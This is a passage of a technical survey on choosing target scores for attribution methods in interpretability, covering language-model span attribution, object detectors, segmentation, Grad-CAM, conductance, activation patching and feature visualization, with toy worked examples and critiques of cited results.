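These differences come partly from the attribution method. As with heat maps, the probability and log-probability can rank the tokens differently only because Integrated Gradients follows a path. Gradient times input would rank the tokens identically for both, and it would keep the prompt tokens in the same order whether or not the generated words were eligible.

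Numerical error may also account for some of the disagreement. On this model, the contributions from Integrated Gradients often added up to a total far from the change in the score. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As the text fades in, the router switches between sub-networks, which makes the score jump in ways the gradients don't capture. The median error was 56% of the score's change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's selections to those for the real text, the error was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Comparing two runs that use the same score but different numbers of steps would show how much of the disagreement comes from this error.

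Even with these errors, the rankings were informative. Removing tokens in order of credit beat a random order for 91% of the explained tokens, and adding them back in order did so for 78%. Nguyen argues that such tests should match the contract by changing only the eligible features and measuring the same score. For a span, this means scoring the original response again instead of letting the model write a new one.

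The framework also covers diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several rounds. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", a user could explain a half-finished text, identify the round that fixed the answer as "Paris", or identify the prompt words that led to the final answer. The experiments on such a model measured only the error in Integrated Gradients, so they did not compare these targets.

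Nguyen is the paper's only author and works at Guide Labs, a company. Every experiment uses the same attribution method, and the main results come from one model and 120 short questions, with only 60 in the routing test. The argument about the self-attribution fallacy relies on a hypothetical developer, not a study of how often people make the mistake. Users of the contract must still decide which question to ask. The contract is useful as a checklist, and the experiments give good reason to fill it in, but the percentages and correlations may not hold for other models.

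### What a summed log-probability hides

A sum over a span does not show where in the response a prompt word had its effect. If a word adds 2 to the log-probability of one output token and subtracts 2 from another, its total is zero, the same as for a word with no effect.

The result also depends on what replaces a missing prompt word. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood in its place, giving more weight to those that fit the rest of the prompt. A word's credit is then

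$$A = \log \frac{p(\text{response} \mid \text{full prompt})}{p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with that word unknown})}$$

This avoids feeding the model broken sentences, but it limits the credit that a predictable word can receive. The average in the denominator includes the real word, weighted by its probability $q$ given the rest of the prompt. The denominator is therefore at least $q$ times the numerator, so $A$ cannot exceed $-\log q$. A word with $q = 0.99$ can receive at most about 0.01, however much the response depends on it. If a question names the same person twice, each mention makes the other predictable, and both may get very little credit.

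### The answer and the reasoning before it

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, so a user can explain the steps, the answer or both. One test question in *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leads from the voice actor Townsend Coleman to the film *Sing*, then to its director, Garth Jennings, and finally to the consonants in his surname.

| Text explained | What can receive credit | Question |
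|---|---|---|
| Answer | Prompt only, with the reasoning fixed | What did the answer still take from the prompt? |
| Answer | Prompt and reasoning | Which steps and which prompt words supported the answer? |
| Reasoning | Prompt only | What in the prompt led to these steps? |
| Reasoning and answer | Prompt only | What in the prompt supported the whole response? |

If the reasoning stays fixed, there may be little credit to divide for the answer, because the reasoning has already named Jennings by the time the model writes the consonants. Suppose that hiding the prompt's evidence lowers the answer's probability only from 0.99 to 0.95, a drop of 0.04 in log-probability, while the summed log-probability of the reasoning falls by 20. The answer would then account for about 0.2% of the total drop, and an explanation of the whole response would almost entirely explain the reasoning.

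DeltaTrace can explain any span of a fixed response. It runs the model once with the original prompt and once with the prompt tokens of interest replaced by end-of-text markers. It then divides the difference in the span's summed log-probability among the replaced tokens, giving positive credit to tokens that support the span and negative credit to tokens that oppose it.

To trace the difference backward, DeltaTrace replaces each gradient with the slope of a straight line between the values from the two runs. A unit that was on in one run and off in the other can therefore pass credit back, even if its gradient is zero for the original prompt. When an operation multiplies two changing numbers, DeltaTrace credits each with its own change times the average of the other. If an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2, the product rises from 0.2 to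 1.2. The weight gets 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of this increase and the value gets 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on the model Qwen3-8B. One kind of test measured how much of the evidence marked by annotators was among each method's highest-ranked tokens. In most tasks, DeltaTrace explained the whole response, including the end marker, so it also gave credit to whatever made the model stop there. In variable tracking, where the model follows a chain of assignments, DeltaTrace explained only the answer. The closest earlier method was FlashTrace, which traces importance backward through a multi-token response.

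| Task | Text explained by DeltaTrace | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find two facts in a long text | Whole response | 67.2% | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| Find eight facts in a long text | Whole response | 13.6% | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| Variable tracking, average | Answer only | 87.8% | 76.6% | 79.4% |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine facts | Whole response | 85.4% | 75.0% | 87.5% |

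(The HotpotQA figures are the share of questions for which a method found every supporting fact.)

These results do not show which target is better for finding evidence, because the tasks differ as well as the targets. A fair comparison would explain both the answer and the whole response on the same questions. The variable-tracking result does suggest that answer tokens can be enough to locate evidence in the prompt, since a ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the credits.

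DeltaTrace also had the best score on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that deletes the highest-ranked tokens and measures how quickly the response's probability falls. This result is weaker evidence because the test uses the same end-of-text markers and response score as DeltaTrace. The annotated evidence is a more independent check.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, explain one generated token at a time. The credit for input token $i$ is

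$$A_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

where $M_i$ estimates how much information flows from that token to the explained position through the attention layers. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how sharply the gradient of the explained token's log-probability changes with the input token. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions at that position before and after masking the input token. The main experiments set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

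HETA therefore mixes two targets, since $S_i$ concerns the explained token and $I_i$ concerns the whole distribution. Suppose masking a word leaves the explained token's probability at 0.6 but changes the probabilities of the other two tokens from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.22, so the word can receive credit for a token whose probability it did not affect. HETA's credits are also never negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against the explained token.

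Pramanik and colleagues built a test set of 2,000 texts, each with a passage from a story, a science passage and a question about the science. They explained the first token of the model's answer, which it gave without reasoning first. Their score is the credit on the science passage minus the credit on the story. On the model GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80 and the next-best method scored 3.60. However, they define the credits to add up to 1, so the score should never exceed 1. If the figures are percentages, HETA gave the science passage only about five percentage points more credit than the story.

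They also report that HETA's scores vary by less than 1% when the decoding settings change, while other methods' scores vary by more than 2%. Settings such as the sampling temperature affect which token the system picks, but not the logits that the model computes for a given text. Much of the variation in this test could therefore come from explaining different tokens.

Applying a single-token method to a long chain of reasoning would require a separate explanation for every token, and HETA is already slow on long texts. DeltaTrace is better suited to whole spans because it explains the sum over a span's tokens in one backward pass. Explaining only the first token of an answer is also risky, because if the answer begins with "the", the attribution mostly explains that word.

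A model can also write its reasons after giving an answer. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an explanation relies on the same parts of the question as the answer. They used two Llama models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, and computed separate attributions for the answer and the explanation, with the summed log-probability of each text as the target. The average rank correlation between the two attributions was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients.

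An attribution for the answer and one for the explanation are poor substitutes for each other. But a low correlation between them doesn't prove that the written reasons are false. The explanations could be up to 400 tokens long, so their scores include many words that have little to do with the choice of answer. LIME's random sampling also adds noise. Admoni and colleagues raised the correlation by training the models, but an improvement under one attribution method did not carry over to the other.

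### Boxes

An object detector returns a list of detections. Each has a box, a probability for every class and often an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. Masking part of the image can move a box, relabel it or remove it, so there may be no fixed output to track.

D-RISE, a method for explaining detectors, handles this by comparing detections. It masks the image at random many times and runs the detector on each version. It then scores every new detection $j$ by its similarity to the original detection $d$:

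$$s(d,j) = \text{overlap}(d,j) \times \text{class similarity}(d,j) \times \text{objectness}(j)$$

Overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is the cosine similarity between their lists of class probabilities. D-RISE keeps the highest score for each masked image and adds up the masks, weighted by these scores. Regions that help the detector find the same object again when left visible become bright.

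The product does not show which part of the detection changed. A score of 0.5 could mean that the box moved and now overlaps the original by half, or that the box is unchanged but its objectness has halved. A bright region might therefore affect where the detector places the box or whether it finds the object.

Class similarity can also stay high when the label changes. If the original probabilities were 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and masking swaps them, the label changes but the cosine similarity is still 0.92. Someone who wants to know why the detector chose "cat" would learn more from a map based on the probability of "cat" alone, and could make a second map from the overlap to explain the box's position.

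### Masks

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, which gives it a separate set of logits for each one. Seg-Grad-CAM extends Grad-CAM to these models by adding up the logits of one class $c$ over a chosen set of pixels $M$:

$$S = \sum_{(i,j) \in M} S_c^{(i,j)}$$

The set could be a single pixel, one object or the entire image. The rest of the method is the same as Grad-CAM.

When logits are summed over pixels, large areas can dominate the total and opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose a feature raises the "road" logit by 1 at 900 pixels in the middle of a road and lowers it by 9 at 100 pixels along the kerb. Its total effect is zero, even if it changes the label of every pixel along the kerb. The pixels in the middle may already have been so clearly road that a higher logit made no difference. To explain where the model draws the boundary, a user could sum the difference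 between the "road" and "pavement" logits over only the pixels near the kerb.

Even when the target is one object's pixels, a Seg-Grad-CAM map can highlight other objects, because the method averages each channel's gradient over all positions, as Grad-CAM does. If the chosen pixels belong to one car, the channels that respond to cars get high weights, and the map can highlight every car in the photograph, including those that had no effect on the chosen pixels.

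## How can credit for a class be placed on an intermediate layer?

Grad-CAM and Seg-Grad-CAM place credit on a hidden layer, but the score they explain comes from a class's logits, not from a hidden unit's activation.

Adding a hidden layer to the toy model shows what moving the credit changes. Suppose the network first computes three hidden units, $h_1 = x_1$, $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_3 = x_3$, and then computes the logits from them:

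- A = $h_1$ + $h_2$
- B = 2$h_1$ + 0.5$h_3$
- C = 0

Each logit is the same function of the input as before. Gradient times input also works at the hidden layer, with each unit's activation in place of an input value.

| Score | Credit to $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Credit to $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit A | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 3 |
| Logit A minus logit B | 0, 1, −0.5 | −1, 2, −0.5 | 0.5 |

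The totals match because both layers divide the same score. For the contrast between A and B, $x_1$ gets no credit at the input because it adds 1 through $h_2$ and subtracts 1 through $h_1$, two opposing effects that only the hidden layer shows.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute a map for class $c$ as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and save the activation maps $A^k$ of one convolutional layer, normally the last. Each channel $k$ has its own map, with 14 by 14 positions in VGG-16.
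2. Compute the gradient of the class logit $S_c$ with respect to every value in every map.
3. Average each channel's gradient over all $Z$ positions to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the maps and replace negative values with zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

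5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The class affects only the second step. For example, a layer might have three positions and two channels, one for pointed ears with activations 4, 1 and 0, and one for floppy ears with activations 0, 1 and 3. If the weights for "tiger cat" are 0.5 and −0.5, the weighted sums are 2, 0 and −1.5, and setting negative values to zero gives a final map of 2, 0 and 0. For "boxer", the activations are the same, but if the weights are reversed, the final map is 0, 0 and 1.5.

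Selvaraju and colleagues tested the ReLU in step 4 by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs. The error rate was 59.7% with the ReLU and 75.0% without it. They attribute the difference to negative values marking other classes. However, taking the absolute value of every gradient lowered the error slightly further, to 58.2%, even though this turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. They point out that the test hardly measures class sensitivity, because most ImageNet images contain only one class.

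### Earlier and later layers

When Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" at progressively earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps located the cat less and less well. Units in early layers respond to small patches and simple local features, whereas units in the last convolutional layer respond to larger parts of objects and still correspond to positions in the image. The evidence for this trend is example pictures, not measurements.

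The averaging in step 3 probably also contributes. In some networks, the last convolutional maps are averaged and passed straight to a linear classifier, so a channel's gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses nothing. The map before the ReLU then sums to the logit, apart from any constant term. In an earlier layer, an edge-detecting channel might have a gradient of 1 at the cat's ear and −1 at a fence behind it. Its average gradient is zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the map, even though both edges affect the logit.

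Units in the fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer have no position in the image, so there is no heat map to draw. The explanation is instead a ranking of units, and the user needs a way to measure each unit's importance.

### Activation, influence and conductance

The simplest ranking uses activation, but a strongly active unit may have no effect on the class, or may count against it. The influence measure of Leino and colleagues uses the average gradient instead. Along the straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, the internal influence of unit $y$ on score $F$ is

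$$\text{Influence}^y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path travelled.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, propose conductance, which also takes into account how much the inputs change and how the unit responds to them:

$$\text{Conductance}^y = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

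The product inside the integral comes from the chain rule. An input affects a unit, which affects the score, and Integrated Gradients adds up these effects over all the units in a layer. Conductance keeps each unit's effect separate, so it measures how much of the credit flows through that unit. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the score from the baseline to the input.

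The formula seems to require a separate calculation for every pixel, and Dhamdhere and colleagues' own implementation was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it equals a path integral computed on the hidden layer itself:

$$\text{Conductance}^y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

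Software therefore only has to record how much the unit's activation changes at each step and multiply that by the gradient of the score. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this version to rank neurons in a transformer that scores search results.

Three tiny networks, adapted from examples by Dhamdhere and colleagues, show how the measures differ. Each has one input $x$, one hidden unit $y$ and a baseline of zero. (The paper prints the first function as a maximum and puts the second input just below 1, but neither example works that way.)

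| Network and input | Activation | Gradient times activation | Influence | Conductance | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 2x$, output $\min(y, 1)$, $x = 1$ | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $y = x$, output $\max(y-1, 0)$, $x = 1.1$ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $y = -x$, output $y$, $x = 1$ | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Conductance has to match the change in output here because each layer has only one unit. In the last network, Dhamdhere and colleagues think the influence of 1 has the wrong sign. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity and doesn't have to add up to the output. Both numbers are correct, as in the earlier investor example. Raising the unit's value would raise the output, but its actual value of −1 lowered it.

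Dhamdhere and colleagues compared all four measures on a GoogleNet image classifier, explaining the logit of the top-ranked class. They switched off highly ranked filters one at a time on 100 images and correlated each measure with the fall in the logit. They also picked the most important filters for sets of five classes and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone.

| Measure | Correlation with fall in logit | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
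|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation had the highest correlation, but Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test gives it an artificial advantage, because switching off a single filter is much like taking a gradient. Conductance had the better accuracy figures, although each set of classes had only about 100 test images. On a model that classified the sentiment of reviews, influence had a correlation of −0.43 with the effect of removing a filter, so it often pointed in the wrong direction.

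### Classifiers built from a few units

Leino and colleagues tested whether a small group of units could represent what VGG16 had learned about a class. For each of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer, they measured the unit's influence on the class's softmax output, averaged over images of that class. They kept the units with the strongest positive and negative influence and set the rest to zero. They then used the reduced network as a detector for that class, for example by treating every class other than chainsaw as "not chainsaw". For comparison, they built other detectors from the units with the highest average activation. The table shows each detector's recall, the share of the class's images that it recognised.

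| Class | Full model | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best detectors built from units chosen by influence used less than a quarter of the layer, and as few as 1% of the units could match the full model. When units were chosen by activation instead, detectors needed at least half of them to match the full model and recognised nothing with about 1%.

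The comparison with activation is the most convincing part. The improvement over the full model is harder to interpret, because removing units that support rival classes makes the network more likely to answer "chainsaw". Such a detector may be useful, but it no longer behaves like the model it is supposed to explain. False alarms would normally reveal this bias, but Leino and colleagues report a precision of 1.0, meaning no false alarms, for all 15 classifiers in the table, including the full models. This suggests that the test contained few images that could be mistaken for the class. The researchers also tried many group sizes and kept those with the best recall, and they do not mention checking the chosen sizes on new images.

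In another test, they switched off units in order of influence. A single ranking for the whole class worked nearly as well as a separate ranking for each image. This was not true of pixels, which is unsurprising because a pelican can appear anywhere in a photograph but may activate the same units wherever it is.

Changing the target also changed which units were most influential. Leino and colleagues used units in an earlier, convolutional layer to explain the probability of "sports car" for a photograph of one. The two most influential units responded to the wheel and the side of the car. When they instead explained the probability of "sports car" minus that of "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the hard roof. This is a real case of the roof-and-tyres distinction in TruLens' example, but the evidence is only a few pictures.

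These early results come from an old image classifier, and their relevance to modern language models depends on newer tests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradient-based attribution to find neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token position separately. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied the same task in pythia-1b and narrowed the circuit, the set of components that carries out the task, to 18 neurons and one attention head, which moves information between positions. This circuit was nearly as necessary and sufficient as the full set under study, which had about 6,000 times as many MLP neurons. The paper does not claim that the circuit is the model's complete mechanism.

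Small groups of units can control a class-like choice in transformers too, though choosing between two verb forms is a much narrower task than recognising a chainsaw among 1,000 classes. The method used to rank units still matters, since *RelP* (2025) found more faithful neuron circuits for verb agreement with relevance patching than with Integrated Gradients.

### Activation patching

Gradients estimate what would happen if an activation changed. Activation patching makes the change and measures the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

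1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. A common score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", written LD. The component's effect is the share of the difference that it restores:

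$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In the toy model, changing the clean input (1, 1, 1) to the corrupted input (1, 0, 1) lowers the difference between logits A and B from 0.5 to −0.5. Restoring $h_2$ returns the difference to 0.5, so $R$ is 1. Restoring $h_1$ or $h_3$ has no effect because their activations are the same for both inputs, although both units received negative credit for this contrast in the earlier table.

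Patching explains the difference between two prompts, not the whole prediction. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of replacing activations for "The Colosseum is in" with those for "The Louvre is in", which locates the components that deal with the landmark. Replacing them with activations for an Italian version of the original sentence would instead locate the components that deal with language.

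The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on that component. If an answer requires two heads, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one damages it. If one head can stand in for the other, restoring either brings the answer back, and corrupting only one leaves it intact.

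Testing every component separately takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient of the score. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared these estimates with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The correlation was 0.983 and the two lists of top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, but the rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60. Attribution patching is therefore good at finding the few heads with large effects but much less reliable for ranking the rest.

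### Logit difference or probability

Zhang and Nanda changed the score while keeping the patches the same. One test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads, including two, 10.7 and 11.10, that make the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

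The logit difference detected both opposing heads, but probability missed head 11.10. The corrupted run gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold of 0.027. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the probability started at 0.0005 and missed both heads, but the logit difference could still detect them.

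In the other test, GPT-2 XL recalled facts about named subjects. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and compared the effect at the last token of the subject's name with the effect at the name's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio of last to middle, probability | Ratio of last to middle, logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| A similar subject in place of the original | 4.33 | 1.22 |
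| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

An influential hypothesis holds that models process such facts at the last token of the subject. Results measured by probability appear to support it strongly, while those measured by logit difference support it weakly or, when the input is corrupted with noise, count against it. The choice of corruption also made a large difference. In the test with names, changing which names were corrupted revealed three important heads that the original corruption had mostly missed, whichever score was used.

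Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by heads that raise the logits of all names equally. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer it when scores disagree, but they describe weaknesses in every option.

| Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | Can rise because a patch damages the model |
| Single logit | Can reward components that raise many logits |
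| Log-probability | Barely changes once the answer is nearly certain |
| Probability | Exaggerates changes near a tipping point and hides them elsewhere |
| Accuracy or rank | Misses partial effects |

The logit difference can make a patch that breaks the model look like a partial recovery. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" in the clean run and 4 lower in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model and leaves both names equally unlikely produces a difference of zero, which counts as 50% recovery. Checking the two logits separately would reveal the problem.

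### Newer scores and remaining problems

According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), logit-difference recovery is now standard, but researchers often add a second measure. *Test, then Route* (2026) also records whether a patch flips the answer, and counts a flip only if the two answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30. This rule would exclude the wrecked model in the previous example. For questions with four options, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the average change across all four, because some components help by lowering the logits of wrong answers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both logits and probabilities because they give complementary information.

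Counting only the cases where a patch flips the model's answer would miss large effects. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the model favoured the correct name by about 3.5 logits on average. A patch that cut this margin by 3 logits would remove 86% of the preference, yet the answer would typically stay the same.

Components that oppose the correct answer cause problems even when the score can detect them. If helpful components contribute 5 to the logit difference and opposing ones contribute −2, the full model scores 3. A circuit with only the helpful components scores 5, so it appears to recover 167% of the full model's score. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Explaining the KL divergence from the clean prediction would penalise the excess, but it would also track changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the question.

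The dependence on corrupted prompts also remains. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by computing gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt and ranking components by the patterns that the gradients share. It reports results similar to or better than those of attribution patching on 12 tasks in two small models. The method still needs a target, because someone has to define the task's loss before its gradients can be computed.

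## What does it mean to explain a hidden unit or representation?

Conductance and patching measure what a hidden unit contributes to an output. Explaining the unit itself means treating its activation as the score and attributing that score to the input.

In a new version of the toy model, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are hidden units, which an earlier layer computes from two pixels that both equal 1:

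- $x_1$ = 0.75$p_1$ + 0.25$p_2$
- $x_2$ = $p_1$
- $x_3$ = $p_2$

All three units still equal 1, so the logits for A, B and C are still 3, 2.5 and 0. The table shows three scores a user could take from this layer, where $h$ is the list of the layer's activations. Each unit's credit is its gradient times its input.

| Score | Question it answers | Toy example | Credit to $p_1$, $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
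| One unit's activation, $h_j$ | What in the input activates this unit? | $x_1$ | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Projection onto a direction, $v \cdot h$ | What in the input moves the layer along this direction? | $x_2 - 0.5x_3$ | 1, −0.5 |
| Similarity to a reference, $r \cdot h$ | What in the input makes its representation resemble the reference? | $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | 1.75, 1.25 |

Each of these scores is a projection onto a direction. For a single unit, the direction has a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the others. For similarity measured this way, the direction is the reference's activations, which in the example are the input's own, (1, 1, 1). The direction in the second row is the difference between the last-layer weights of A and B, so the projection equals logit A minus logit B. Most directions have no such simple link to an output.

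### What activates a unit

Any method that can explain a logit can explain an activation, but the map may be hard to read. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, tested this on variational autoencoders, which compress an image into the activations of a few units and then rebuild it. They chose types designed to make each unit track one property, such as a shape's position or size. From 120 such networks per dataset, they picked the one whose units had the least similar maps, which should have been the easiest to interpret. Even there, one unit responded to a handwritten digit but not to a similar one, and another switched from the inside of a square to its edges when the image changed slightly.

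Training the networks to separate the properties more strongly made the maps slightly less alike on one dataset and more alike on the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that a network can compute both the position and the size of a shape from its edges. Two units can therefore represent different things and still have the same heat map.

Feature visualization tries to show what a unit represents by creating an image that activates it strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the basic problem as

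$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, a_i^l(x)$$

where $a_i^l(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ for image $x$. The search usually starts from random noise and follows the gradient. An attribution explains why a particular photograph activated the unit, whereas $x^*$ shows what would activate it most.

The search also needs a target. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and colleagues, lists these objectives:

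| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activation over all positions |
| Layer | The squares of all the layer's activations |
| Class logit | A class's output before the softmax |
| Class probability | A class's output after the softmax |

The difference between logits and probabilities matters here too. In the original toy model, following the gradient of logit A would mainly strengthen $x_1$, while following the gradient of A's probability would mainly strengthen $x_2$ and weaken $x_3$. Olah and colleagues found that optimising logits gave better-looking images than optimising probabilities. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to suppress its rivals, but Olah and colleagues suggest that the softmax may be harder to optimise.

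Without constraints, the search tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit but doesn't resemble anything in real photographs. Researchers therefore penalise fine patterns, require the image to keep activating the unit when it is slightly shifted or rotated, or use a second network that has learned what natural images look like. Stronger constraints give more realistic images, but make it harder to tell which details come from the unit and which from the constraints.

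A single generated image can also mislead. The image for one unit in GoogLeNet looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several images and required them to differ, some had no eyes, but all had fur texture. Photographs from the dataset also suggested that the unit responds to this texture. One that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

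### Directions and sparse autoencoder features

Another GoogLeNet unit responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Olah and colleagues take such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to interpret. An alternative is to interpret a direction, which combines several neurons. Optimizing an image to maximize the summed activations of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron produced black-and-white mosaics. In their experience, though, random directions seemed meaningful less often than single neurons did, though still often.

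A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from data. It is an auxiliary network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a small number of learned features, chosen from a much larger set. In a common design, feature $j$ has the activation

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

which is a projection with a threshold. A user can explain it in the same way as any other unit. If $w_j$ is (0, 1, −0.5) and $b_j$ is −0.2 in the toy model, the feature's activation is 0.3. Gradient times input gives the pixels (1, −0.5), which adds up to 0.5, and the threshold accounts for the other −0.2. If $b_j$ were −0.6, the feature would be off and both gradients would be zero, so the map could not show what was close to activating it.

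Each feature also has a second direction, which it adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the layer and which can differ from $w_j$. An explanation of why the feature is active should use $w_j$, while an explanation of its effect on the output depends on the second direction. Attribution graphs cover both steps because they trace paths through features like these to the output.

### From the unit to the decision

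In the toy model, the credit of (0.75, 0.25) accounts for the whole activation of $x_1$, but $x_1$ contributes nothing to the choice of A over B because it adds 2 to both logits. Pixel $p_1$ favours A through $x_2$. A reader who compared the map for $x_1$ with the map for A over B might still conclude that $x_1$ is the reason for the choice, because $p_1$ gets the most credit in both.

An explanation of the decision therefore also needs the link from the unit to the output. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, adds this link. It starts layer-wise relevance propagation at a class output but lets only chosen units pass relevance on:

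$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance that has reached unit $j$, and $z_{ij}/z_j$ is the share of that unit's total input that comes from unit $i$ in the layer below. The switch $m_j$ is 1 for chosen units and 0 for the others in that layer. Choosing the class "dog" and a channel that responds to fur gives a map of where fur supported "dog".

In the toy model, starting from logit A gives $x_1$ a relevance of 2 and $x_2$ a relevance of 1. Propagating only the relevance of $x_1$ back to the input gives the pixels (1.5, 0.5). Starting from logit B gives the same map. CRP correctly shows that $x_1$ supports each class, but only comparing the two maps shows that $x_1$ doesn't separate the classes.

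The backward pass can also start at the unit itself. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses both kinds of map for a network that makes predictions about cell types from DNA sequences. Starting at a cell type's output shows which DNA bases affect that prediction through the unit. Starting at the unit's activation shows what the unit detects, regardless of how later layers use it. For $x_1$, the two maps differ only in scale. A convolutional channel has an activation at every position, and later layers may use only some of them, so its two maps can highlight different places.

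### Evidence from concept relevance propagation

Achtibat and colleagues found a case of a unit that is active but hardly matters to the class being explained. Four filters in a VGG-16 classifier responded to buttons or keys and activated on similar parts of the same photographs. For the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons received positive relevance, and one for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. The photograph also activated the fourth, filter 446, but that filter received no relevance. For "laptop", the signs of the first three were nearly reversed, and filter 446 again received little or no relevance. It was highly relevant to a different class, "typewriter keyboard".

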